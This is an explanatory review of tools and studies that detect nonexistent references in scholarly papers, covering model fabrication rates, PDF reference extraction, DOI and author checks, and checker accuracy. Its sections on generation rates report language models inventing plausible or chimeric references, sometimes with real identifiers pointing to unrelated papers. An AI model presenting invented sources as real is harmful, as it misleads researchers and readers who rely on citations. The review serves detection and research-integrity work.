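# Detecting nonexistent bibliographic references in scholarly papers at scale

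## What counts as a nonexistent reference

Scholarly papers list their sources so that readers can check their claims, but some of these lists include works that nobody ever wrote. Such entries existed before chatbots but have become more common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that the share of references they could not match to any work stayed roughly level until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and then climbed. The likely main cause is large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, which can write a correctly formatted reference to an imaginary article. Reviewers rarely have time to check references by hand, and several groups have built software that looks each one up. The software has to pick out a small number of invented entries from a very large number of real ones, many of which contain mistakes.

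*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines an invented entry from a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The entry lists its authors as Alex Brown and James Wilson, names that could belong to many people. Its title, "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", pairs a believable technique with a believable purpose. The venue is a "Journal of Software Engineering" and the year is 2023. The entry has no volume, page range or identifier, so a checker has little to test. None of the four fields looks wrong by itself, but Xu and colleagues searched Google Scholar and other major databases and found no article that combines them.

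Checkers look for that record in two ways. The quicker way is to follow an identifier. A digital object identifier, or DOI, is a code that a publisher registers for one work, and entering it at doi.org should lead to that work's page. PubMed IDs work the same way for biomedical papers, as do arXiv numbers for arXiv preprints. If an entry has no identifier, a checker searches a bibliographic index, a database that lists the title, authors, venue and year of published works. PubMed covers biomedicine and DBLP covers computer science, while Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar cover many fields. No index is complete, so a failed search on its own is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, even adopted a rule that a failed lookup never counts as a sign of nonexistence.

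A fabricated reference, then, is one that describes a work that does not exist, whoever or whatever produced it.

### Why language models write plausible references

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking a likely continuation of the preceding text. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the problem to this training objective, which favours fluent and plausible text over accurate text. Later training on human ratings can make the problem worse, because raters tend to mark down "I don't know" and reward a confident answer. References are easy for a model to fabricate because they follow a rigid template, and each research field has its own stock of surnames, title words and venues that the model can recombine without looking anything up.

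Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, fairly objected that if prediction were the whole explanation, one would expect every reference to be wrong. Repetition in the training data could explain why some are right. A famous paper's reference appears there so often that the most likely continuation is also the correct one, whereas for an obscure paper the most likely continuation is a blend of similar references. Consistent with this, when Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, the titles that kept recurring were famous ones such as "U-Net" and "NeRF". The share of generated references that failed their check also rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025, and recent papers have had the least time to be mentioned elsewhere. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*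 reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o in mental health research, where 6% of references on major depressive disorder were fabricated, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder.

Some fabricated references repeat earlier ones. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, found that a NeurIPS paper's reference to a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d" also appeared word for word in an early version of another preprint. Ansari suggests that a model learned it there, though the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves. Models seem to repeat earlier fabrications only rarely. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models 50 published passages that had each carried a fabricated reference, with that reference removed. The models seldom reproduced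 the removed reference, and when they fabricated one, it was usually new.

### How often models fabricate references on request

Models invent references when someone asks for references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found no formal citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for them. The rates below therefore describe answers to requests for references, and they overstate how often invented references reach print, because authors catch some of them.

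The most widely quoted figures are now dated. They come from April 2023, when Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, though GPT-4 fabricated 70% of the book chapters it cited. Xu and colleagues later asked 13 models, mostly from 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share of references with no closely matching title in any database ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

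Topaz and colleagues made the broadest measurement from 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it in full. Of 24,518 responses, 55% named a paper that no index contained. Some of the models were old or very small, and for the five released in 2026 the figure was 35%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time, and 21% of the answers it gave were fabricated. The smallest model, Ministral 3B, fabricated 98%.

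In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested three models in March 2026 on neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of brain injury and stroke. They switched retrieval off, asked for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics, and told the models not to fabricate. The fabrication rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. With only ten references per topic, the rates varied widely by topic. Grok-4 fabricated none of its references on refractory intracranial pressure but nine out of ten on multimodal monitoring.

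The task probably explains part of the spread between studies. A model that may choose any ten references on a topic can fall back on well-known papers, which it can't do when it has to fill one particular gap. The model's settings also matter. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references for each of 1,000 papers, and more of them could be verified when the model spent more computation before answering. One of the more favourable results comes from *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), in which ChatGPT Pro 5.5 supplied 44 papers for a single physics project, all with the correct title, authors, year and journal.

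Web search should help, because a model can then copy a reference from a page. The best data on this are about web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected the links that ten search-equipped systems cited. They counted a link as hallucinated if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, held no copy. Between 3% and 13% of links met this definition, though a few may be real pages that the archive missed. When three newer models could call a link-checking tool while they wrote, dead links of all kinds fell below 1%. These rates are well below those for models working from memory, but they are not directly comparable, because a reference with a working link can still have a wrong title or an invented author. The newest model in Topaz and colleagues'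 study dates from May 2026, and how later models perform is unknown.

### From typing error to invention

Errors in references vary in severity. The mildest are typing errors, such as a wrong year or a misspelt name. Software also introduces errors. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found in *Testing Our Foundations* that the ACM Digital Library's data listed an author named Chesñevar as "Ches nevar".

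An altered real reference departs further from the record but still refers to one identifiable work. Xu and colleagues found a 2021 paper that cites Kenny and Keane's "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The real title begins "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning" and continues with a long subtitle. Most checkers compare titles by a score called title similarity:

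title similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer title)

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other. The cited title has 42 characters and the real one 150, so the distance is at least 108 and the similarity at most 0.28. A common threshold for a match is 0.9, so the reference fails, although any specialist would recognise the paper. Such alterations can occur even when the author is careful. Sixteen papers cite the image-recognition method AugMix under a title it never had, and Xu and colleagues traced the error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions.

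A chimeric reference is a fabricated reference made from parts of real publications. It may combine a real title with invented authors, or an invented title with a real identifier such as a DOI. In the mental health study, 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o gave for fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles. A reader who clicks such a link and sees a real paper may not check whether it matches the reference.

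The most extreme case is a reference that is entirely invented, as with Brown and Wilson. Any reader could spot a few of these, including an entry in Ansari's collection credited to "Firstname Lastname and Others".

The estimated share of total fabrications among nonexistent references depends on how researchers searched for them. Ansari classed 66 of 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025 as total fabrications, using a list that the detection company GPTZero had compiled. Denny and colleagues classed only 13 of their 30 that way. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least some invented authors in each case. But Denny and colleagues had specifically searched for real titles with the wrong authors, an error that a title search misses.

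### Existence, accuracy and support

A reader can check whether a cited work exists, whether the reference describes it correctly, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. A reference that passes one check can still fail the next. In Topaz and colleagues' test, 7,581 responses named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was right in 97% of these and the year in 96%, but the author list was right in only 52%, typically because the model kept the true first author and made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 located real papers about equally often, in 78% and 77% of responses, but Opus named the authors correctly in 79% of those cases and Sonnet in 29%.

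Answering the third question, whether the source backs the claim, requires the source's text. An entailment check tests whether that text supports the claim. People misreported sources long before language models did. Denny and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of computing-education papers whose authors sometimes misreported the conclusions of studies they cited.

### Competing definitions

The first two questions are separate in principle, but researchers draw the line between them in different places. The hard cases are real titles with false authors. Denny and colleagues give an example. The entry cites "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a real 2023 conference paper, with the correct venue and DOI, but it lists as authors three well-known computing-education researchers who did not write it.

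Zhao and colleagues would accept this reference because they check only whether the title exists. They measure how far the share of unmatched titles has risen above its level before language models and treat the excess as fabricated, without judging single entries. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues' biomedical audit in *The Lancet* compared each reference with the record behind its identifier, then searched four databases for the titles of those that did not match. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) allows one wrong attribute but counts a reference with two or more as nonexistent. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) accepts an entry if it identifies a real work by compatible authors, ignoring differences of venue or year and small variations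 in names.

| Study | A reference counts as fabricated if | Verdict on the "Programming Is Hard" entry |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | its title matches no known work (counted as excess over the earlier baseline) | Not fabricated |
| Topaz and colleagues' audit, as CIDRAP reports it | it does not fit the record behind its identifier, and no database has its title | Not fabricated |
| Sakai and colleagues | no such paper turns up, or a similar one differs in at least two key attributes | Not fabricated: only the authors are wrong |
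| Denny and colleagues | it contains verifiably false bibliographic information | Fabricated |
| Russinovich and colleagues | the work does not exist, or its author list differs substantially | Fabricated |

A written definition can also cover more than the procedure used to apply it. Another of Denny and colleagues' entries has a real title, false authors and an impossible page number, and those two wrong attributes should satisfy the rule set by Sakai and colleagues. But Sakai and colleagues' software sends a reference to a human reader only if its title scores below 0.9 against every database, so the person who applies the rule would never see an entry with an exact real title.

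The same disagreement affects the generation rates. Walters and Wilder counted a work as real only if both its title and authors nearly matched, so they would have counted the "Programming Is Hard" entry as fabricated. Seifi and Seyfi would have scored it as a major error, one step short of fabrication. Topaz and colleagues, who tested 26 models, would have called it verifiable. In their test, about 15% of all responses named a real, resolvable paper with a faulty author list, and some of these would be classed as fabricated under a stricter rule on authors. The ranking of tools on HALLMARK, a benchmark for reference checkers, also changes with the definition.

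### Measuring a checker

Once a definition is fixed, four counts describe how a checker performs. In the invented example used here, 200 of 100,000 references are fabricated.

| | Fabricated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of fabricated references that the checker flags: 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of real references that it wrongly flags: 998 of 99,800, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged references that are in fact fabricated: 180 of 1,178, or 15%. The base rate is the share of fabricated references in the whole collection, here 0.2%. Writing d for the detection rate, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate,

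precision = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When few references are fabricated, a checker that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of what it flags. If half the references were fabricated, the same checker would have a precision of 99%.

Xu and colleagues' checker was much less precise on published conference papers than on references newly generated by language models. It flagged about half of the generated references, and a manual check of 400 of those flagged confirmed 98% as invalid. In the published papers, it flagged 2,530 references, which sixteen assistants reviewed over about a month, confirming 739, or 29%, as invalid. Precision probably fell mainly because invalid references are rarer in published papers, though extracting references from PDF files also introduces errors that model output does not have. Precision also depends on whether real works with wrong details count as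 nonexistent. Excluding the 136 such references among the 739 lowers it to 24%.

Detection rates are harder to establish, because nobody knows how many fabricated references a large collection contains. Xu and colleagues sampled 400 references that their checker had passed and found nothing wrong with any of them. This is evidence against a high error rate, but zero errors in 400 is still statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 0.75%, or some 16,000 missed entries in their collection of 2.2 million references. To get a firmer figure, researchers need a test set in which they already know which references are fabricated.

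## Extracting references from papers

A checker can't look up a reference until it has the title, authors and identifier as separate pieces of text. Most papers circulate as PDFs, which record which characters to draw and where on the page. A PDF normally has no marker for where the reference list starts, where one entry ends or which words form a title. Even the space between two words may be only a gap between letters, with no space character in the file. Software has to reconstruct all of this, and any mistake can make a real reference look nonexistent.

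*HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) divides a checker's work into extracting the entries, recognising the fields in each one, and matching them against a database. One of its examples is a 1985 article by Valerie Abbott and two co-authors, "The representation of scripts in memory", in the *Journal of Memory and Language*. If the recogniser fails to separate the title from the journal name, the title grows from 39 characters to 71, and its similarity to the true title falls to 1 − 32/71, or 0.55. A checker with the usual threshold of 0.9 would then flag a real, correctly cited article.

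### Rules for a known layout

Simple rules can extract many of the references when all the papers follow one format. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) converted papers from four computing conferences to plain text. Their program keeps the text between the last occurrence of "references" or "bibliography" and the next occurrence of "appendix", or the end of the file if there is none. It starts a new entry at each number in square brackets. Within each entry, it searches for DOIs and arXiv numbers, then tries patterns for 12 reference formats to extract the title, authors and venue.

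The extraction rules depend on the paper's layout. An author-year list has no bracketed numbers to split on, and if an appendix contains the word "references", the program starts reading there and misses the list. Bienz and colleagues also accepted only exact matches, so that an invented entry couldn't pass by resembling a real one. This left about 5 to 10 references per paper for a person to check. Some of these were real works, such as preprints cited in an earlier version, or conference papers that the databases didn't consistently hold.

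### GROBID

Most large audits use GROBID, an open-source program that replaces such rules with machine-learning models trained on hand-labelled papers. According to GROBID's documentation, the models work in a cascade, each using the output of the one before. A converter first turns the PDF into a stream of words, each with its font, size and position on the page. A segmentation model then labels every line as part of the title page, body, footnotes, bibliography or another zone. Further models split the bibliography into entries and label the words in each entry as author, title, journal, date and so on. Smaller models break up the author string and convert dates to a standard form. An early error can spread through the cascade, although the developers train the later models on noisy input to help them recover.

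The usual measure of a reference parser is the F1 score, which combines the share of its results that are right with the share of the true items that it recovers. A perfect parser scores 1. GROBID's developers report about 0.87 for references in 1,943 biomedical articles and about 0.90 for 2,000 biology preprints. If wrong and missing results are equally common, a score of 0.87 means that about 13% of the parser's results are wrong and that it misses about 13% of the true items. Many of these errors don't matter to a checker, which can find a work without its page numbers. But fabricated references are rare, so damaged titles can outnumber them even if the parser damages only a small share of titles.

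GROBID can also miss most of a reference list. In pilot tests on computational-linguistics papers, Sakai and colleagues found that it often missed the later pages of lists that ran over several pages. In some cases it returned only about 10 of a paper's 50 references. The output may not look wrong, because those 10 entries may be complete and correct. If a fabricated reference is equally likely to appear anywhere in the list, a checker that receives only 10 of the 50 references has at most a 20% chance of catching it.

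Another risk comes from an optional GROBID feature, described on its *Consolidation* page, that sends each parsed reference to Crossref and uses the returned record to correct and complete it. This suits someone building a citation index, but it is dangerous for a checker because it may remove the errors that the checker is looking for. By default, GROBID guards against wrong Crossref matches by comparing only the first author's surname, so a chimeric reference that keeps the real first author could come out repaired. The output does mark each entry as "consolidated" or "extracted", and a checker can switch the feature off.

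### Reading the page as an image

Instead of reading a PDF's internal text, a program can render each page as an image and recognise the characters in it, which is called optical character recognition (OCR). Sakai and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used MinerU, which analyses page images, to find the reference section and extract its blocks of text, then parsed those blocks with GROBID. GROBID therefore no longer had to find the reference list, the step at which it had failed. They obtained 741,656 references from 17,842 papers. The median per paper was 39 overall and between 35 and 40 at each of the six conferences, which suggests that the pipeline wasn't losing whole pages at any of them. Some of the entries it flagged were still the result of OCR or parsing errors.

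Page images help most with word boundaries. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (Foppiano, Khamassi and Gupta, 2026) compared GROBID, with and without an added layout detector, against four image-based systems on 4,521 biomedical and materials-science articles. On the materials-science articles, GROBID with the detector nearly matched the best image-based system in character error rate (6.1% against 5.7%) but had a much higher word error rate (10.5% against 5.9%). The extra errors were mostly words still broken by a hyphen and missing or misplaced spaces, which occur because a program that reads the internal text must infer spaces from the positions of letters. The comparison covered only body text, but titles in reference lists pass through the same conversion.

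Image-based systems that generate the text with a language model can misread or invent words. Image-based systems also cost more than GROBID. Foppiano and colleagues put the cost of plain GROBID at $205 to $272 per million papers on ordinary processors, compared with more than $3,000 for the cheapest image-based system and more than $11,000 for olmOCR, a generative one.

Sakai and colleagues' own toolkit uses less compute. It reads the PDF's text with a program called Docling, rejoins entries split by a page break, and labels the fields with a Python version of GROBID's models. It takes about seven seconds per paper on a recent laptop, including six for extraction.

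### Language models as parsers

A general language model can also parse references, and it copes better with layouts that were rare in GROBID's training data. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (Zhu, Colavizza and Romanello, 2026) tests GROBID and seven models, mostly from 2025, on whole documents. The table gives F1 scores for GROBID and for Qwen3-VL-32B, one of the strongest models tested.

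| Documents | GROBID | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| English journal articles | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Social-science papers, mostly German | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| German papers with references only in footnotes | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| German papers with references in footnotes and a final list | 0.45 | 0.43 |

GROBID had an advantage on the English articles because the project that compiled them also trained the GROBID model used in the test, on closely related data. The last two rows cover only 20 and 12 papers, but an audit that runs GROBID on history or law journals will probably still miss much of what they cite. Footnotes also contain short forms such as "Ebd.", the German equivalent of "ibid.", which refer back to an earlier note and have no title to look up.

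Most of the models found the references fairly easily but had more trouble turning a long list into structured data in one step. DeepSeek-V3.1 often reached its output limit partway through a long bibliography, and the truncated result was unreadable. Zhu and colleagues got better results by having a model extract the references first and parse them in a separate step. This raised Mistral-Small's score from 0.61 to 0.74 on the English articles and from 0.56 to 0.81 on the mostly German papers. They recommend GROBID for conventional papers and language models for the rest.

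Xu and colleagues' checker parses each reference with GROBID and calls a small Qwen model only if the parsing fails or if every database and web search comes back empty. The model extracts the fields again from the raw text, and the checker repeats the searches. Because only references about to be flagged get this second reading, it can remove false alarms but can't catch fabrications that the first pass missed. A model trained on the literature might also return the title of a well-known paper in place of the garbled or invented one on the page. A checker can guard against this by accepting a title only if its words appear in the raw entry.

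### Source files

All of these errors come from reconstructing references from a printed page, which isn't always necessary. Many authors in mathematics, physics and computer science write in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which commands mark each entry in the reference list. They often keep their references in a BibTeX file, which labels the title, authors and year of each one. A checker that has this file can skip extraction and start matching, provided it ignores entries the paper never cites. Many journals also produce an XML version of each article, with tags around every reference.

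arXiv holds the LaTeX source of most of its papers, and PubMed Central supplies XML for its open-access articles, but a reviewer usually receives only a PDF. Sakai and colleagues note that BibTeX data are rarely available in practice. Publishers use different XML formats, and GROBID's developers describe the files as often incomplete and inconsistent. The developers maintain a separate program to convert these files to a common format.

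### An audit that found 17% phantoms

İlter audited the same papers twice, and the results show how much the choice of input can matter. In January 2026, *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research (939 of 5,514) were "phantoms", which could not be traced to any work. The program extracted citations from PDF text, tested any identifiers, and searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the titles. It labelled a citation a phantom if its DOI failed or if no title in the search results reached a similarity of 0.5.

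The first version had warning signs. İlter had attributed 78.5% of the phantoms to parsing failures but still included them in the headline figure. The program had also left 1,780 citations as "unknown", and İlter argued that some of these were probably phantoms too, so the true rate might be nearer 27%. In a projection from the 17% figure, half of all citations became unverifiable within about four generations of surveys.

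A question from Rafał Wrona prompted İlter to repeat the audit, this time from the papers' LaTeX files. The second version, from November 2026, found 13 fabricated or probably fabricated references among 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. That is less than a hundredth of the first figure. None of the 939 phantoms was among the 13, so as a detector of fabricated references the first program had a precision of zero and a detection rate of zero. İlter traced each phantom to the source files:

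| Why version 1 called it a phantom | Number | Verified as the cited work | No such reference in the source | Other, none judged fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a weak title match | 737 | 518 | 166 | 53 |
| DOI did not resolve | 154 | 121 | 20 | 13 |
| Almost no title match | 48 | 13 | 22 | 13 |
| Total | 939 | 652 | 208 | 79 |

The failed DOIs had looked like the best evidence of invention, since an identifier either resolves or it doesn't. The program found DOIs with this pattern:

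`10\.\d{4,9}/[-._;()/:A-Za-z0-9]+`

It matches "10.", then four to nine digits, a slash, and an unbroken run of letters, digits and certain punctuation marks. The run ends only at a space or at a character outside the set. In one paper the space after a DOI had disappeared during conversion, so that the text read:

`10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps:…`

The real DOI ends at the second long number. But the pattern permits letters, full stops, colons and slashes, so it also captured the "URL" label and the web address that follow. The program then tried to resolve the whole string, which no publisher had registered, and recorded it as a hallucinated identifier.

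A stricter pattern can stop sooner:

`10\.\d{4,9}/[-._;()/:A-Za-z0-9]+?(?=[.,;]*(URL|http|\s|$))`

The question mark after the plus sign makes the match as short as possible, so it ends at the first character followed by "URL", "http", a space or the end of the text, ignoring any punctuation in between. The match continues past `3544548` because `.3581340` comes next, then stops after `3581340` because `.URL` comes next. This returns the valid DOI, `10.1145/3544548.3581340`.

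Of the 154 failed DOIs, 116 had extra text attached in this way. Another 33 were cut short, many to `10.48550/ar`, the start of an arXiv DOI. The stricter pattern would not have repaired those, because the missing characters were no longer attached. When any DOI fails, it is better to search for the title before concluding that the reference does not exist.

The faulty pattern is nearly the same as the one that Crossref's *DOIs and matching regular expressions* recommended in 2015, which matched 74.4 million of the 74.9 million DOIs that Crossref had seen. Crossref warned that where a space is missing, the pattern can catch trailing characters along with the DOI. Crossref's version requires the DOI to fill the whole string, but this would not have helped here, because every character in the joined string is allowed in a DOI.

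Missing spaces also damaged titles. Search engines look up words, so a search for a title that has become one long word may return nothing relevant. The first program set aside any citation in which fewer than one character in ten was a space (in normal English, about one in six is), but a citation that had lost only some of its spaces could still pass this check.

Other phantoms were never references. İlter found no counterpart in the source files for 208 of them, which appear to be fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. Across all categories, 920 of the 5,514 supposed citations had no counterpart, including 153 that the program had marked as valid.

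The program extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contain 3,079 references, about a third of the total, and nine of the 13 fabrications. The paper-by-paper statistics listed these papers with a phantom rate of zero, as if all their references existed.

İlter withdrew the 17% figure, the projection and a claim that the rate had been stable for 16 months, since the papers spanned only four and a half months. The 95% interval for the new rate, based on 13 cases, runs from about 0.08% to 0.25%, and it should be wider because the fabrications cluster in a few papers. İlter also judged the doubtful references alone, but no plausible error in those judgments would bring the rate back near 17%.

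### Found, not found and not checked

Sakai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues reviewed every flagged reference by hand. Audits that do this are much less prone to this kind of inflation, because a person who looks at the PDF can see that an entry is a piece of a table. But hand review can't recover references that the software never extracted, so the first safeguard is to read source files wherever they exist. When only a PDF is available, an audit can still test whether its extracted lists are complete. In a numbered list, the last number should equal the count of extracted entries, and a survey paper with no extracted references is almost certainly an extraction failure. İlter recommends reporting such failures separately and checking a sample of the positive findings by hand before publishing a rate.

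The other safeguard is to record one of three outcomes for each reference. A reference is "found" if a lookup returned a matching work, and should be "not found" only if every lookup finished without a match. If a database refused the query, a connection timed out or the entry was unreadable, the checker should record "not checked". In İlter's second procedure, a single failed lookup keeps an otherwise unmatched reference out of the "not found" group.

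Such failures are common in large audits. During the second audit, DBLP was unavailable and arXiv's title search stopped working partway through. When GROBID's developers tested 10,000 PDFs, sending the references to Crossref, 467 documents failed on the free service and 85 on the paid one. Suppose a checker processes 10,000 references, of which 20 are fabricated, and 1% of its lookups time out. Recording timeouts as "not found" would wrongly flag about 100 real references, five times the number of fabricated ones, while recording them as "found" would miss any fabricated references among them. An audit should put unchecked references in neither group and exclude them from the total when it calculates a rate.

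## Checking DOIs and other identifiers

When a reference includes a DOI, a PubMed ID or an arXiv number, a checker can look up the record directly instead of searching by title. But finding a record only shows that the identifier exists, and some fabricated references include real identifiers.

### From identifier to record

A DOI check has four steps:

1. Clean the identifier. The program removes any "https://doi.org/" at the front and stray punctuation at the end. An arXiv DOI also has to lose its version suffix, such as "v1", because DataCite, the agency that handles these DOIs, registers only the form without it.
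2. Look it up in the Handle System, the network of servers that stores the current web address for each DOI. Programs can query it through doi.org.
3. Fetch the registered metadata. The agency that registered the DOI, often Crossref or DataCite, holds the title, authors, venue and year. DOI Foundation's *DOI Resolution Documentation* includes a "Which RA?" service for finding the right agency. A program can also ask doi.org for the record as data in place of a web page.
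4. Compare the record with the reference, field by field.

The reply in step 2 contains a code. According to the DOI Foundation's *REST API Response Format*, 1 means success, 2 means an error occurred during the lookup, 100 means the DOI was not found, and 200 means the DOI exists but lacks the requested data. Only code 100 is evidence against a reference, because lookups of real DOIs can also fail. Crossref has described an outage of the Handle System during which its DOIs stopped resolving and publishers' attempts to deposit new ones failed.

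The program should also judge the DOI by doi.org's reply rather than by the publisher's page. Publishers' sites sometimes block automated visitors, and a blocked page looks like a dead link even though the DOI worked.

PubMed and arXiv each hold their own records, so a single query replaces steps 2 and 3 for a PubMed or arXiv number. arXiv's interface returns only a paper's latest title, but authors sometimes rename a paper between versions, so İlter also compared each reference with the title of version 1.

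### Real identifiers on invented references

One of the fabricated references in Ansari's collection has the title "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks", five authors and the arXiv number 2107.13586. That number belongs to a real paper with a different title and authors. Ansari classed this kind of error as the main one in four of the 100 references.

An arXiv number is a year and month followed by a running count, and a PubMed ID is just a running count, so almost any number in the right range leads to some paper. DOIs are less predictable, but models often produce working ones too. Of the 35 references that GPT-4o fabricated in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 12 had a DOI that did not work and 21 had the DOI of an unrelated article. Resolving the DOIs would have exposed only the 12. Comparing each reference's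 title with the title of the article its DOI led to would have exposed the 21 as well. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, classes both problems as "identifier fabrication".

Title comparison works less well when the identifier leads to the paper that the reference distorts, as in two of İlter's nine chimeric references. One cites CodeMixBench with the correct arXiv number, but adds two co-authors to the real two, changes the title and names a conference as the venue. The other gives the correct number for Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, but invents the author list and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. If nothing else in that title changed, its similarity to the real one is 1 − 11/63, or 0.83. That is just below İlter's threshold of 0.85, but a slightly more lenient checker would accept the title and have to compare the author lists to detect the error.

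### How far a DOI check gets alone

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a checker that looks up DOIs but does no title search. The checker flagged 21.8% of the 606 entries that the benchmark labels as hallucinated and 4.3% of the 513 real ones, though neither figure measures DOI checking alone.

Most of the detections came from simple rules, applied alongside the lookup, that flag impossible years and placeholder authors such as "John Doe". Without these rules, the checker can detect only the 38 entries (6% of the 606) that the benchmark's makers gave a nonexistent DOI. That share depends on the benchmark's design, which includes 14 types of error in roughly equal numbers. But broken DOIs also seem to be a minority among fabricated references in published papers. Kim and colleagues classified 72 of these, mostly by a single main fault, and put 10 under DOIs that do not resolve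 and two under real DOIs with false details.

The false alarms are harder to explain because Kim and colleagues kept no record of which real entries the checker flagged. Broken DOIs are an unlikely cause, since they had tested the DOIs of real entries before including them. The rule against future years probably flagged arXiv preprints from February 2026. The checker flagged 4.3% of 513 real entries in one set and 4.2% of 312 in another, which is 22 and 13 entries, and the sets contain exactly 22 and 13 of these preprints. Most of the other real entries date from 2021 to 2023. If this explanation is right, the 4.3% does not measure how often real DOIs fail.

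Only 46% of the benchmark's real entries have a DOI. In the public sets, every real entry from the conferences CVPR and AAAI has a DOI, but none from ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS does. A DOI check can't confirm papers without one, and a checker that treated a missing DOI as suspicious would flag more than half of the real entries.

### Real works with faulty identifiers

Authors also attach wrong identifiers to real works. İlter's second audit found 41 such references:

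| Problem | References |
|---|---|
| DOI belongs to another work | 19 |
| arXiv number belongs to another work | 11 |
| DOI does not resolve | 5 |
| Paper renamed after its first arXiv version, and identifier points elsewhere | 4 |
| ACM code beginning 10.5555 | 2 |

The ACM Digital Library displays the 10.5555 codes as DOIs, but nobody has registered them, so they never resolve. A checker can recognise the prefix and search by title instead. The other 41 errors cluster in a few papers, as fabrications do, with four of the 50 papers accounting for 21 of them.

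A checker that flagged every faulty identifier in this audit would have flagged at least 41 real works and at most 13 fabrications. Checking the identifier's form would not have helped much either. İlter describes three chimeric references in which each DOI begins with the correct prefix for the publisher named in the reference.

### Comparing authors

Once a checker has a record, the author list is often the best evidence, because models tend to get the authors wrong even when the title is right. Programs usually compare surnames, since one source may print "Kevin Leach" and another "K. Leach". Initials can help separate people with the same surname.

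There are two simple ways to score the overlap. The first is the number of shared surnames divided by the number of distinct surnames across both lists. Kim and colleagues' own checker, bibtex-updater, uses this score together with title similarity to choose the best-matching record. The second is the share of cited surnames that appear in the record. The first two rows below use a six-author paper on code writing, which one reference found by Denny and colleagues cites with only four authors.

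| Reference | Shared ÷ all surnames | Cited surnames found in record |
|---|---|---|
| Code-writing paper, two authors missing | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| The same paper cited as "Krueger et al." | 1/6 = 0.17 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| CodeMixBench, two authors added | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| "Programming Is Hard", all authors false | 0 | 0 |

The first score ranks a genuine reference shortened with "et al." below a chimeric one. A program can avoid this by treating "et al." as a special case, but the second score is better for finding invented authors because it ignores missing names. However, it can miss a fabricated reference that gives one correct surname followed by "et al."

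Even a careful comparison produces many false alarms. Denny and colleagues matched surnames exactly where possible, allowed for small spelling differences, used given names or initials as confirmation and made an exception for "et al." Their program flagged 1,278 references whose authors overlapped too little with the matched ACM record. In 450 cases it had matched the reference to the wrong work, such as an ACM paper with a title similar to that of a cited blog post. They examined the other 828 by hand:

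| Finding | References |
|---|---|
| ACM's stored copy of the reference differed from the printed one, which was correct | 229 |
| Error in the author list, usually missing names | 225 |
| Acceptable variant of a real reference | 188 |
| Working-group or similar report, cited in many formats | 150 |
| Other typing error | 22 |
| Unusual substitute for "et al.", such as "and al" | 14 |

So at most 18% of the flagged references had a substantial author error, and most of those were omissions. False names can also have innocent causes. One reference in İlter's audit credits a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A.", which resembles the name of the feature's illustrator, Paweł Jońca. İlter suspects the error came from automatically collected metadata.

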